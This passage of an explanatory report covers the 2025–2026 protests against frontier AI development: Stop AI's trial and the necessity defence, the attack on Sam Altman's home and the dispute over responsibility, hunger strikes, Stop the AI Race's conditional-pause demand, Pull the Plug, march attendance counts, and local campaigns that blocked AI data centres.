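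The defendant must also have had no adequate legal alternative. The police had offered Kaufmyn one a few feet away, and meeting with legislators, as PauseAI does, is another. She could answer that years of lawful campaigning had not stopped the companies, but an alternative can be legally adequate even if it has not yet persuaded anyone.

The third requirement, that her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, is much easier to meet. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins accused the protesters of endangering public safety, and a chained door could be dangerous in a fire. But if Kaufmyn's fear was justified, that risk is tiny compared with the harm she feared.

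The defendant must also have actually believed that her act was necessary, and a reasonable person in her position must have believed it too. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she was sincere. Testimony from an expert such as Russell could help show that a reasonable person might fear advanced AI, but not that a reasonable person would expect padlocking an office door to reduce the danger. The defence is probably weakest on this point. Kaufmyn easily met the last requirement, that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

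A judge can keep the necessity defence from the jury if the evidence on any one element is too weak, and judges in protest cases often do. A leading federal decision, *United States v. Schoon* (1991), concerned protesters who obstructed a tax office in Tucson because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. The appeals court distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law to make a point. It held that necessity can never excuse the indirect kind. The court reasoned that obstructing a tax office would not by itself end the aid, and that the protesters could always petition Congress. Kaufmyn did not object to trespass law, so her protest was indirect, though the federal ruling does not bind California's courts.

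Judges also worry about the consequences of allowing the necessity defence more readily. A jury that acquitted Kaufmyn on that ground would in effect have decided that OpenAI's lawful business was an intolerable evil, which is a question for legislators. Opponents of abortion clinics have tried the same defence, and a court that accepted it from AI protesters would find it hard to refuse it to them.

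Some defendants have won the right to argue necessity. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a California appeals court held that a homeless man convicted of sleeping outdoors was entitled to argue it because he had evidence that the shelters were full. His need was immediate, and sleeping outdoors met it directly. A Washington appeals court went further in 2019, ruling that a trial judge should have let a climate protester who shut a valve on an oil pipeline argue necessity. He had at least stopped some oil, and he could point to decades of lawful campaigning. The nearest equivalent for AI would be halting a training run, which would be far more disruptive than a sit-in and carry much heavier penalties.

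### The verdict

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* mentions necessity. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony and made her "disappointed in humans". According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. If so, three convictions remain.

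Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day served counted as two. She had expected about 30 days. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order. No outlet seems to have reported a verdict for her co-defendants.

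Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. Both IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* described her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. That seems right only if it means jailed after a conviction, because San Francisco's county jail had booked Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn's week in jail attracted reporters, and she had said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences if they helped to spread the message.

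Even before the judge ordered Kaufmyn to stay away from OpenAI, Stop AI had begun to shift its protests from the companies to City Hall. Kaufmyn argues that legislators need to stop the companies, and she hopes to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knows socially. Her reasoning is closer to PauseAI's than that of Stop AI's founders was. But San Francisco's supervisors cannot impose a permanent worldwide ban, and could probably offer at most a resolution in favour of one.

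### Kirchner's disappearance

The events of about two weeks in November 2025 shaped Stop AI's reputation more than any blockade did. Most of what the public knows about those events comes from people in the group who had fallen out with Kirchner, and he has not given his side.

According to a Stop AI leader, whom Goldman identifies as Matthew Hall, Kirchner punched him during an argument about the organisation. Goldman also reports that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group expelled Kirchner, and days later he disappeared. *Motståndet mot AI växer*, the Swedish news site Omni's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, cites a friend who saw him shortly before he disappeared. Kirchner allegedly told the friend that he was finished with the group's approach and that it was too late for nonviolence.

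Members of Stop AI feared that Kirchner might attack OpenAI, and they warned both the company and the police. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack followed, and in July 2026 Kirchner was still missing. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch, saying that the group cared about him and that everyone could learn from past mistakes.

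The lockdown is some evidence that a committed member can lose faith in nonviolence when the group fails to get results, although so far this rests on allegations. Critics go further and treat it as proof that Stop AI breeds violence. But members took the risk of violence seriously enough to report one of their own founders to the police, even though this brought the group terrible publicity, and they would have had little reason to do so if they secretly approved of violence.

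### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to part of an outside gate. Within about an hour, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

Moreno-Gama had brief contact with both campaigns online. PauseAI said that he joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Elmore said that PauseAI's American branch organises in separate channels and that he never held any official role. Stop AI said that he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him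 firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. These are the groups' own accounts, and both have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but nobody has published evidence of a closer connection.

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with eight offences, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. The state charges could bring a sentence of 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. Later that month Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him before trial, Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reported.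 Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might have been seriously mentally ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

The two sides disagree mainly about his state of mind. Prosecutors allege that he planned the attack for weeks and carried a document warning of "impending extinction" and listing executives and investors at AI companies. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had acute psychosis and had started to see a psychiatrist in February. In The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*, she called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of inflating it to please a billionaire. Jenkins replied that she would act the same way whoever the victim was.

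In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been an accomplice, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment while the prosecution is on hold. Ward said the defence was not seeking it for now. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

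### The dispute over responsibility

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames people who say extinction is imminent. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". She named Eliezer Yudkowsky and pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to take in how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects that Elmore raises the stakes. She thinks the lockdown at OpenAI should have served as a warning.

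Such talk could plausibly lead to violence. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone may conclude on his own that using force against them is a defence of others. Krueger said outside City Hall that "these companies have put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging nonviolent action, but many people think force is justified against a man with a gun. The conclusion fails for much the same reasons as Kaufmyn's defence. After an attack on one executive, his company and its rivals would still be training models, and there are still lawful ways to oppose them. Campaigners who warn of extinction could make these points as often as they describe the danger.

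Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objects to treating groups that want to destroy technology by force and groups that want regulation or a pause as one movement. He favors engaging with the second kind because he thinks people whose worries are ignored grow resentful and a few may turn violent, as he says happened with the Luddites. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups.

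Lubrano is describing what the groups want and Weiss-Blatt how their words affect listeners, so both could be right. A lawful group with peaceful aims might still frighten an unstable person into an attack. It might also give such a person a peaceful way to act on his fear. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, says that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". There is little evidence for either effect, and Kirchner allegedly gave up on nonviolent work after years of it.

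If the prosecutors are right about the document, fear of extinction helped determine whom Moreno-Gama attacked. It is much harder to show that he would have harmed nobody without the campaigns. He may have joined the forums because he was already afraid, and a person in a psychotic episode often builds delusions out of whatever is in the news. He could also have learned from people other than activists that AI might kill everyone, since Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Careful planning does not rule out illness, and a verdict on his intent would not establish where his ideas came from.

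It is also hard to infer from the number of attacks whether warnings about AI lead to violence. Suppose ten million people have heard that AI may cause extinction, and one of them attacks an executive. The warnings could have multiplied the risk of violence tenfold or made no difference, and a single case is compatible with both. People can also be hostile to AI without fearing extinction. Fortune (2026) pointed out that anger over jobs and the environment had been building for years. Omni reported that in the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note that read "no data centres".

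Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the effect, campaigners should not necessarily keep quiet. If AI might kill everyone, a small rise in the risk of an attack is a reason to choose words carefully and watch for people in trouble, but hardly a reason to stop warning the public. If the danger is imaginary, the warnings cause fear and a risk of violence without any benefit. Much of the dispute over responsibility is therefore the older dispute about whether the warnings are true, which the criminal case against Moreno-Gama cannot resolve.

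Both groups can still try to influence the people who come to them. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner well enough to notice that he had changed, and they called the police, but they knew almost nothing about Moreno-Gama, who asked one question and left. A strict rule against violent talk protects a forum's other users and the group's name, but it can also drive away someone whom others might have talked out of violence. To avoid that, moderators would need to follow up such questions privately, and a volunteer group with a few dozen active members may not have anyone trained to do it.

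## Hunger strikes, marches and new coalitions, 2025 to 2026

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A chalkboard beside him read "Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to the excerpt in RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026). Within days Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet were fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He fasted for 30 days, about twice as long as in his earlier fast over climate change. Trazzi and Sheremet stopped well before he did.

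Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop immediately and repair the harm they were doing. He said in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that if Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, say publicly that he would pause if the other companies did.

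Neither company seems to have answered the strikers in public, and Reichstadter apparently never got the meeting he wanted. Hunger strikes put most pressure on a target that is responsible for the striker's life, such as a prison governor who must decide whether to force-feed an inmate. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who could go home at any time. The strikes attracted reporters, and the three men could hardly have got as much coverage by handing out leaflets. But readers who already doubted that AI was dangerous may have seen only men harming themselves.

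In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis at Davos whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. He replied, "I think so." Trazzi had fasted to get that answer, and wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed". The answer committed Hassabis to very little, and nobody has shown that the fast prompted the question or the answer.

### Stop the AI Race and the conditional promise

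Trazzi, a former AI researcher who has made a documentary about a Californian AI bill, founded Stop the AI Race. The group held its first march on 21 March 2026, going from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. The marchers demanded only that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

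The invitation from Stop The AI Race (2026) listed ways the companies had already come close to committing to a pause. Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing with a rival that is closer to AGI. But in February Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and Trazzi wanted explicit promises.

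The effect of such a promise depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race. Each gets 3 points if both stop and 1 if both race, while a company that stops alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the name that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave to the laboratories' position. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner would probably lose control of what it had built, each company prefers to stop if the other does, and needs only assurance that the other will.

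A conditional promise can supply that assurance. A company gives up nothing by making it while rivals keep racing, and once every company has made it, they can all stop. The promise is much less useful in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company would make it and then train in secret. The demand includes the word "credibly" to address this, which requires some form of inspection. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Still, an executive who says that AI might kill everyone is in effect claiming that racing alone is worth 2. If he refuses even a conditional promise, people can reasonably ask whether he believes what he says about the danger.

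The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s also asked rivals to stop together. Trazzi's condition is harder to meet because it covers every major laboratory. One Chinese company could release the others from their promises by refusing to stop. The demand also does not define "major". A chief executive could therefore make the promise while expecting never to have to keep it.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected objections that also apply to Trazzi's demand. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American laboratories. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies' heads "could just stop". He is right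 that nothing prevents them, but if one company stopped alone, its rivals, which may be less careful, would continue. Any company can use this argument as an excuse, however, since each can consider itself the careful one.

The demand attracted some people who normally avoid protests. Sloan, the novelist, joined the group's July march because it had an objective that somebody could conceivably meet, and he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

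### From employees to presidents

Stop the AI Race also appeals to the companies' employees. Frontier companies depend on researchers whom they cannot quickly replace, and some of those researchers share the marchers' fears. At the group's September march, protesters called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits, Africanews reported in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). One resignation rarely slows a project, because a colleague takes over the work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests solving this with another conditional promise, in which researchers would agree to leave capability work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier laboratories agreed too.

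Some marchers come from the same small community as these researchers. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* quoted Aleesa Carbo, a student on a fellowship whose graduates go on to companies such as Anthropic. The July march may not have prompted the employees' letter, though the letter appeared less than three weeks later. The breach at Hugging Face became public in between, and Fortune linked the alarm inside the laboratories to the breach.

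By September Amodei and Sam Altman were both asking for government help to slow down. Trazzi complained that the federal government had not responded, and he called a march at a few days' notice to appeal to San Francisco's city government instead. The marchers wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and halt frontier development in the city. The companies trained their models elsewhere, so a city order would have affected their staff far more than their computers.

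On Saturday 14 November the group held rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. The protesters wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence when they met the next week at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explained why in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. If only Anthropic slows down, he said, OpenAI gets the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

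A treaty would bind companies that break their promises as well as those that never made any. But a ban on superintelligence alone is narrower than the pause the group demanded in March, because companies could keep training stronger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent. On 19 November Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reported.

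### Pull the Plug

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in Britain around the end of 2025. According to a Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva, the group has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and some came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

Pull the Plug says it is not against technology or AI. It wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen to resemble the population hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have usually treated these recommendations as advice. Requiring the government to follow them is a much larger demand, because members of parliament would have to give up their say on a major industry.

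The demand also differs from PauseAI's because Pull the Plug wants to change who decides, rather than secure a particular decision. A representative assembly might hear the evidence and vote to build faster, and Pull the Plug would then have to accept a result that PauseAI would campaign against.

Unlike PauseAI, the group disrupts events. In September 2026 one of its members climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, a Turkish news report, says she also spoke of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and of drought caused by data centres. Staff removed her, but a clip of the incident got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Weeks later, at a hotel dinner where a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due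 to speak, four members unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, filmed the protest to show others that they need not feel powerless.

These actions are staged for an online audience, as most protest banners are. The group's funding is a better reason for suspicion. Organisers say that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs Pull the Plug. The donor may simply be frightened by what they see at work, as many employees are. But a donor might also want protesters outside a competitor's door, and critics already suspect large laboratories of using safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. Nobody has produced evidence that the donor chooses the targets, but outsiders cannot check while the name is secret. This secrecy makes it harder for the group to ask for trust, because it campaigns against unaccountable power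 in the AI industry.

Critics also doubt that the crowds are genuine. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, mocked the London march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI UK organised on 28 February 2026, where a speaker promised everyone a hot meal afterwards. The meal is weak evidence that the crowd was hired, since few people would walk around King's Cross on a cold day for a free dinner. The illustrators and data-centre opponents whom reporters met there also had their own reasons for coming.

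### How many people march

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, but the claim rests on very few events. In May 2024 Wired reported "20 or so" people outside a London ministry, as quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. In summer 2025 PauseAI drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" at the latest London march, in November 2026.

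The American figures are just as rough. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by a speaker at the March event in San Francisco, suggests that about 150 people attended. For the July march, Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) gave a figure about twice the San Francisco Chronicle's. None of the counts below comes from the police.

| Date | Place and organiser | Count | Source of the count |
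|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London, PauseAI | about 20 | press: Wired, in Slashdot |
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | a few dozen | press: Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | 100 at the opening rally | press: Evans |
| | | about 300 at the peak | press: Transformer |
| | | more than 300 | organiser: PauseAI |
| | | 500 over the whole day | organiser: Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
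| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about 150 | speaker: *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| | | 189 | organiser's event page: Stop The AI Race |
| | | nearly 200 | organiser: Trazzi, in Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | over 200 | press: San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| | | about 400 | press: Financial Express |
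| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | dozens | press: Africanews |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about 150 | press: AFP, in La Nación |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris, same day of action | about 100 | organiser, in La Nación |
| November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | "hundreds" | press: Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |

In London, attendance rose from 20 in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026, doubling about every five and a half months. PauseAI held the first protest alone but shared the second with Pull the Plug, and PauseAI UK says each group brought half the marchers. If we count only PauseAI's half, attendance doubled about every seven months, as PauseAI UK claims. One marcher guessed from the sign-ups that three people came through Pull the Plug for every one who came through PauseAI, which would make the doubling time about 11 months.

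If attendance had doubled every seven months, the November march would have drawn about 700 people, counting from the full February crowd of 300, or about 350, counting from PauseAI's half of it. The reported turnout of "hundreds" is consistent with both figures and with no growth, so it doesn't show whether attendance was doubling.

San Francisco does not fit the pattern. Starting from about 190 people in March, the rule predicts roughly 400 by mid-November, but only 150 came. The comparison is a little unfair, because the September march took place on a Thursday morning at short notice, and in November the organisers spread their effort over some 20 cities. Even so, the September march past Anthropic's offices drew only dozens of people, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation had led to a sharp rise in volunteer applications to PauseAI. In Paris, fewer than ten people protested in May 2024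 and about 100 in November 2026, so attendance doubled at least every nine months on average.

PauseAI UK expects growth to continue because each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming worried, and stronger AI keeps providing more. But the speaker in San Francisco noticed that, despite all the leaflets, virtually everyone there seemed to know somebody who was going. Marches that recruit through friends can grow quickly at first and then stall when there are no more friends to recruit. PauseAI UK imagines a march of a million people one day, and at its own growth rate London would reach that number around the end of 2032. In its scenario, though, a serious AI accident leads a million people to march much sooner.

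### Marching together for different reasons

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the London marchers in February, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. Many had come for other reasons. A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, and three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Other marchers worried about data centres and water, and several told Transformer that most people do not need AI tools. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

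The pause would do little for most of the illustrators. Trazzi's group wants companies to stop training larger models but would leave existing ones in use, so the models that already imitate the illustrators' work would remain on sale. A law requiring companies to pay for training data would help the illustrators but hardly reduce the risk of extinction.

Each side still has something to gain. People who fear extinction get a bigger crowd, experienced organisers and speakers who can describe harm that has already happened to them, but they lose control of the message. The London march ended in a church hall, where Real Media reported that dozens of people discussed what to do next. One participant recalled that people at one table could agree only that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. He had come because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but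 he is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. The general hostility to technology companies left him doubtful about joining another coalition march.

Joining the coalition gets campaigners against present harms more press attention and the support of well-known scientists, but it also adds their numbers to a warning that many of them have long considered free advertising for AI companies. Lurken argued that the two sets of concerns need not compete. That is true in speeches, but it would be harder to maintain when bargaining with a government. If a government offered artists a copyright law but refused a pause, half the coalition might have little reason to keep marching.

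The two San Francisco protests give a rough idea of how many people a coalition adds. Most of the crowd in March expected AI to go rogue. For July, Trazzi brought in 13 groups and passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's warning that about half the participants would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". If half did, between 100 and 200 participants were there because they worried about extinction, no more than in March, and all the growth came from the new groups.

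*You should come to the AI protest* urged readers worried about extinction to accept these allies, because the official demand would still be a conditional pause. That is probably the most workable arrangement, since people can support one demand for different reasons. It might also help to find a fear both sides share. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

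The demand can change when another group leads. Pull the Plug called a national march for 5 December 2026 to demand regulation and democratic oversight. Its appeal, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the spread of data centres, but does not mention extinction or a pause. People can sign up to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Opposition to data centres had already helped link the February march to a wider movement. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that supported the march, coordinated several protests around Britain against data centres on the same weekend.

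## Local campaigns against AI data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, warehouses full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city and often need water for cooling. Unlike a training run, a building needs land, power and permits, so opponents can try to block it at several stages. Since 2024 residents have stopped or delayed projects worth many billions of dollars this way. Most of these residents wanted to protect their bills, water and surroundings rather than restrain AI.

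### What residents object to

Campaigners' reasons vary from place to place. In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch listed the common ones as higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space.

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills because it adds demand where power may already be scarce, and because it may need new substations and power lines whose cost the utility spreads across all its customers. A project proposed for Cleveland in 2026 would have drawn 150 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 homes, according to WYSU's *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village* (2026). In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition grew sharply after the power company moved to take about 300 properties by compulsory purchase for a transmission line, according to Jefferson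 Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

The companies say that critics exaggerate the water problem. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) cited Sam Altman's claim that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one almond. Even if he is right, a town has to worry about how much one site takes from the local supply. The same article described a project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure.

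Secrecy makes these disputes worse. Developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly to keep land prices down, and residents may hear of a project only weeks before the vote. In Festus, Missouri, a resident called the process "ready, fire, aim" and complained to the council that it had less than 30 days to change a law, annex farmland and rezone hundreds of acres, the Jefferson County Leader reported.

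### How a town stops a project

A developer needs land where local zoning rules allow data centres, or must ask for the land to be rezoned. A planning commission typically holds a public hearing on the request and makes a recommendation, and then the council votes. Opponents can persuade the council to refuse the rezoning, or to remove data centres from the list of permitted uses. The city can also refuse a building permit, as Cleveland did in May 2026 without giving details of its reasons.

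Some developers withdraw before a vote. In August 2025, a developer withdrew its application in St. Charles, Missouri, after residents complained about secrecy and possible water contamination. KCUR (2025) reported that the council then unanimously banned new applications for a year. In February 2026, New Brunswick, New Jersey, stopped a small project in less than two weeks. More than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80.

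A large turnout at a public meeting does not always stop a data centre proposal. The council in Hermantown, Minnesota, met for nearly six hours and spent much of that time listening to the public, with some people shut outside because the building was full. It then voted 4–0 to rezone land for a proposed data centre, according to MPR News' *Controversial northern Minnesota data center proposal advances despite opposition* (2025).

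Residents who lose such a vote may be able to force a referendum, recall the councillors who voted for the project, or sue over a procedural fault. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reported that 17 ballot measures on data centres had advanced in that year's elections by September 2026. Legal threats can also work against residents. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a ban after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to pass one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

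### Peculiar, Missouri, 2024

Peculiar is a town of about 6,000 people some 20 miles south of Kansas City. In January 2024 its mayor, Doug Stark, announced Project Harper, a technology park on 504 acres. The developer, Diode Ventures, planned to spend $1.5 billion and put up as many as seven buildings near a new electricity substation, Data Center Dynamics reported. Diode said the project would bring new revenue to the city and the school district, according to the Portland Press Herald.

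Opponents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, which wanted to keep the data centre out altogether. The group's main concerns were the view, noise and property values, according to *Diode Ventures*, an entry in Baxtel's directory of data centres. Members planted yard signs, staffed a booth at the farmers' market and signed petitions. One night in October they gathered in a field to pray, and the prayer leader compared them to David facing Goliath, according to WebJosh's *A Rural Missouri Town Fights Big Tech, and Itself*.

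Diode Ventures answered questions about power and water on its website, in *Harper Road Technology Park Updates*. A manager at the electricity company promised to keep service affordable and reliable. The head of the local water district looked forward to supplying the site but had not yet worked out what improvements it would need, so residents still didn't know one of the costs they might have to share. Neither reply addressed the view or the noise.

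The town's council, the Board of Aldermen, first sent the rezoning back to the planning body, which later split 3–3 and made no recommendation. In October, 13 people spoke against the project at a public hearing. Bassett reported in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* that the aldermen then voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses in the town's light industrial zone, and said that city staff had misled them. In *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*, Ledonne described the vote as a reversal of an earlier approval.

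Baxtel records the project as withdrawn before construction. Within ten months of the first announcement, the residents got everything they had asked for from a board that could grant it in one vote. But a later board could put data centres back on the list, and the vote did not prevent Diode or its customer from building the same capacity in another town.

### Blocked, delayed or moved

Three organisations publish running counts. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and sells its full reports. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, surveys public officials and monitors regulatory filings and local media. Its totals appeared in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs the third tracker. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data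 center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarised its figures. Data Center Watch and Heatmap both gain customers if opposition looks like a serious business risk.

| Counter | Period | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | all of 2025 | $156 billion | blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | blocked or delayed |
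| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | $260 billion | cancelled after local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | $130 billion | cancelled after local opposition |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion | stopped by local opposition |

Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

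Many of the projects in Data Center Watch's totals are only delayed, although news reports often describe them as projects that towns "stopped". The first count, which covered two years, included $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so delays made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The published summaries of later counts usually give one combined figure.

Relae's 16 projects are easier to interpret. Local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are harder to attribute to protest, because the developers may have failed to secure electricity or funding. A denial may not end a project either. In Pennsylvania, one resident said developers were still pursuing a project her community had rejected and had offered households $10,000 each to support it, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter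 of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. The published totals don't show how many projects moved to another site.

### Moratoria from town halls to Congress

Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 300 cities, towns and counties had imposed bans or moratoria on data centres by October 2026. Some acted before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centre development for six months because companies had approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium until 2031 to protect its water supply.

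Statewide pauses have been harder to win. Legislators had proposed them in 14 states by the end of March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature became the first to pass one, in April. The bill would have stopped new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She supported a moratorium, but her office wanted exemptions for some projects already under way.

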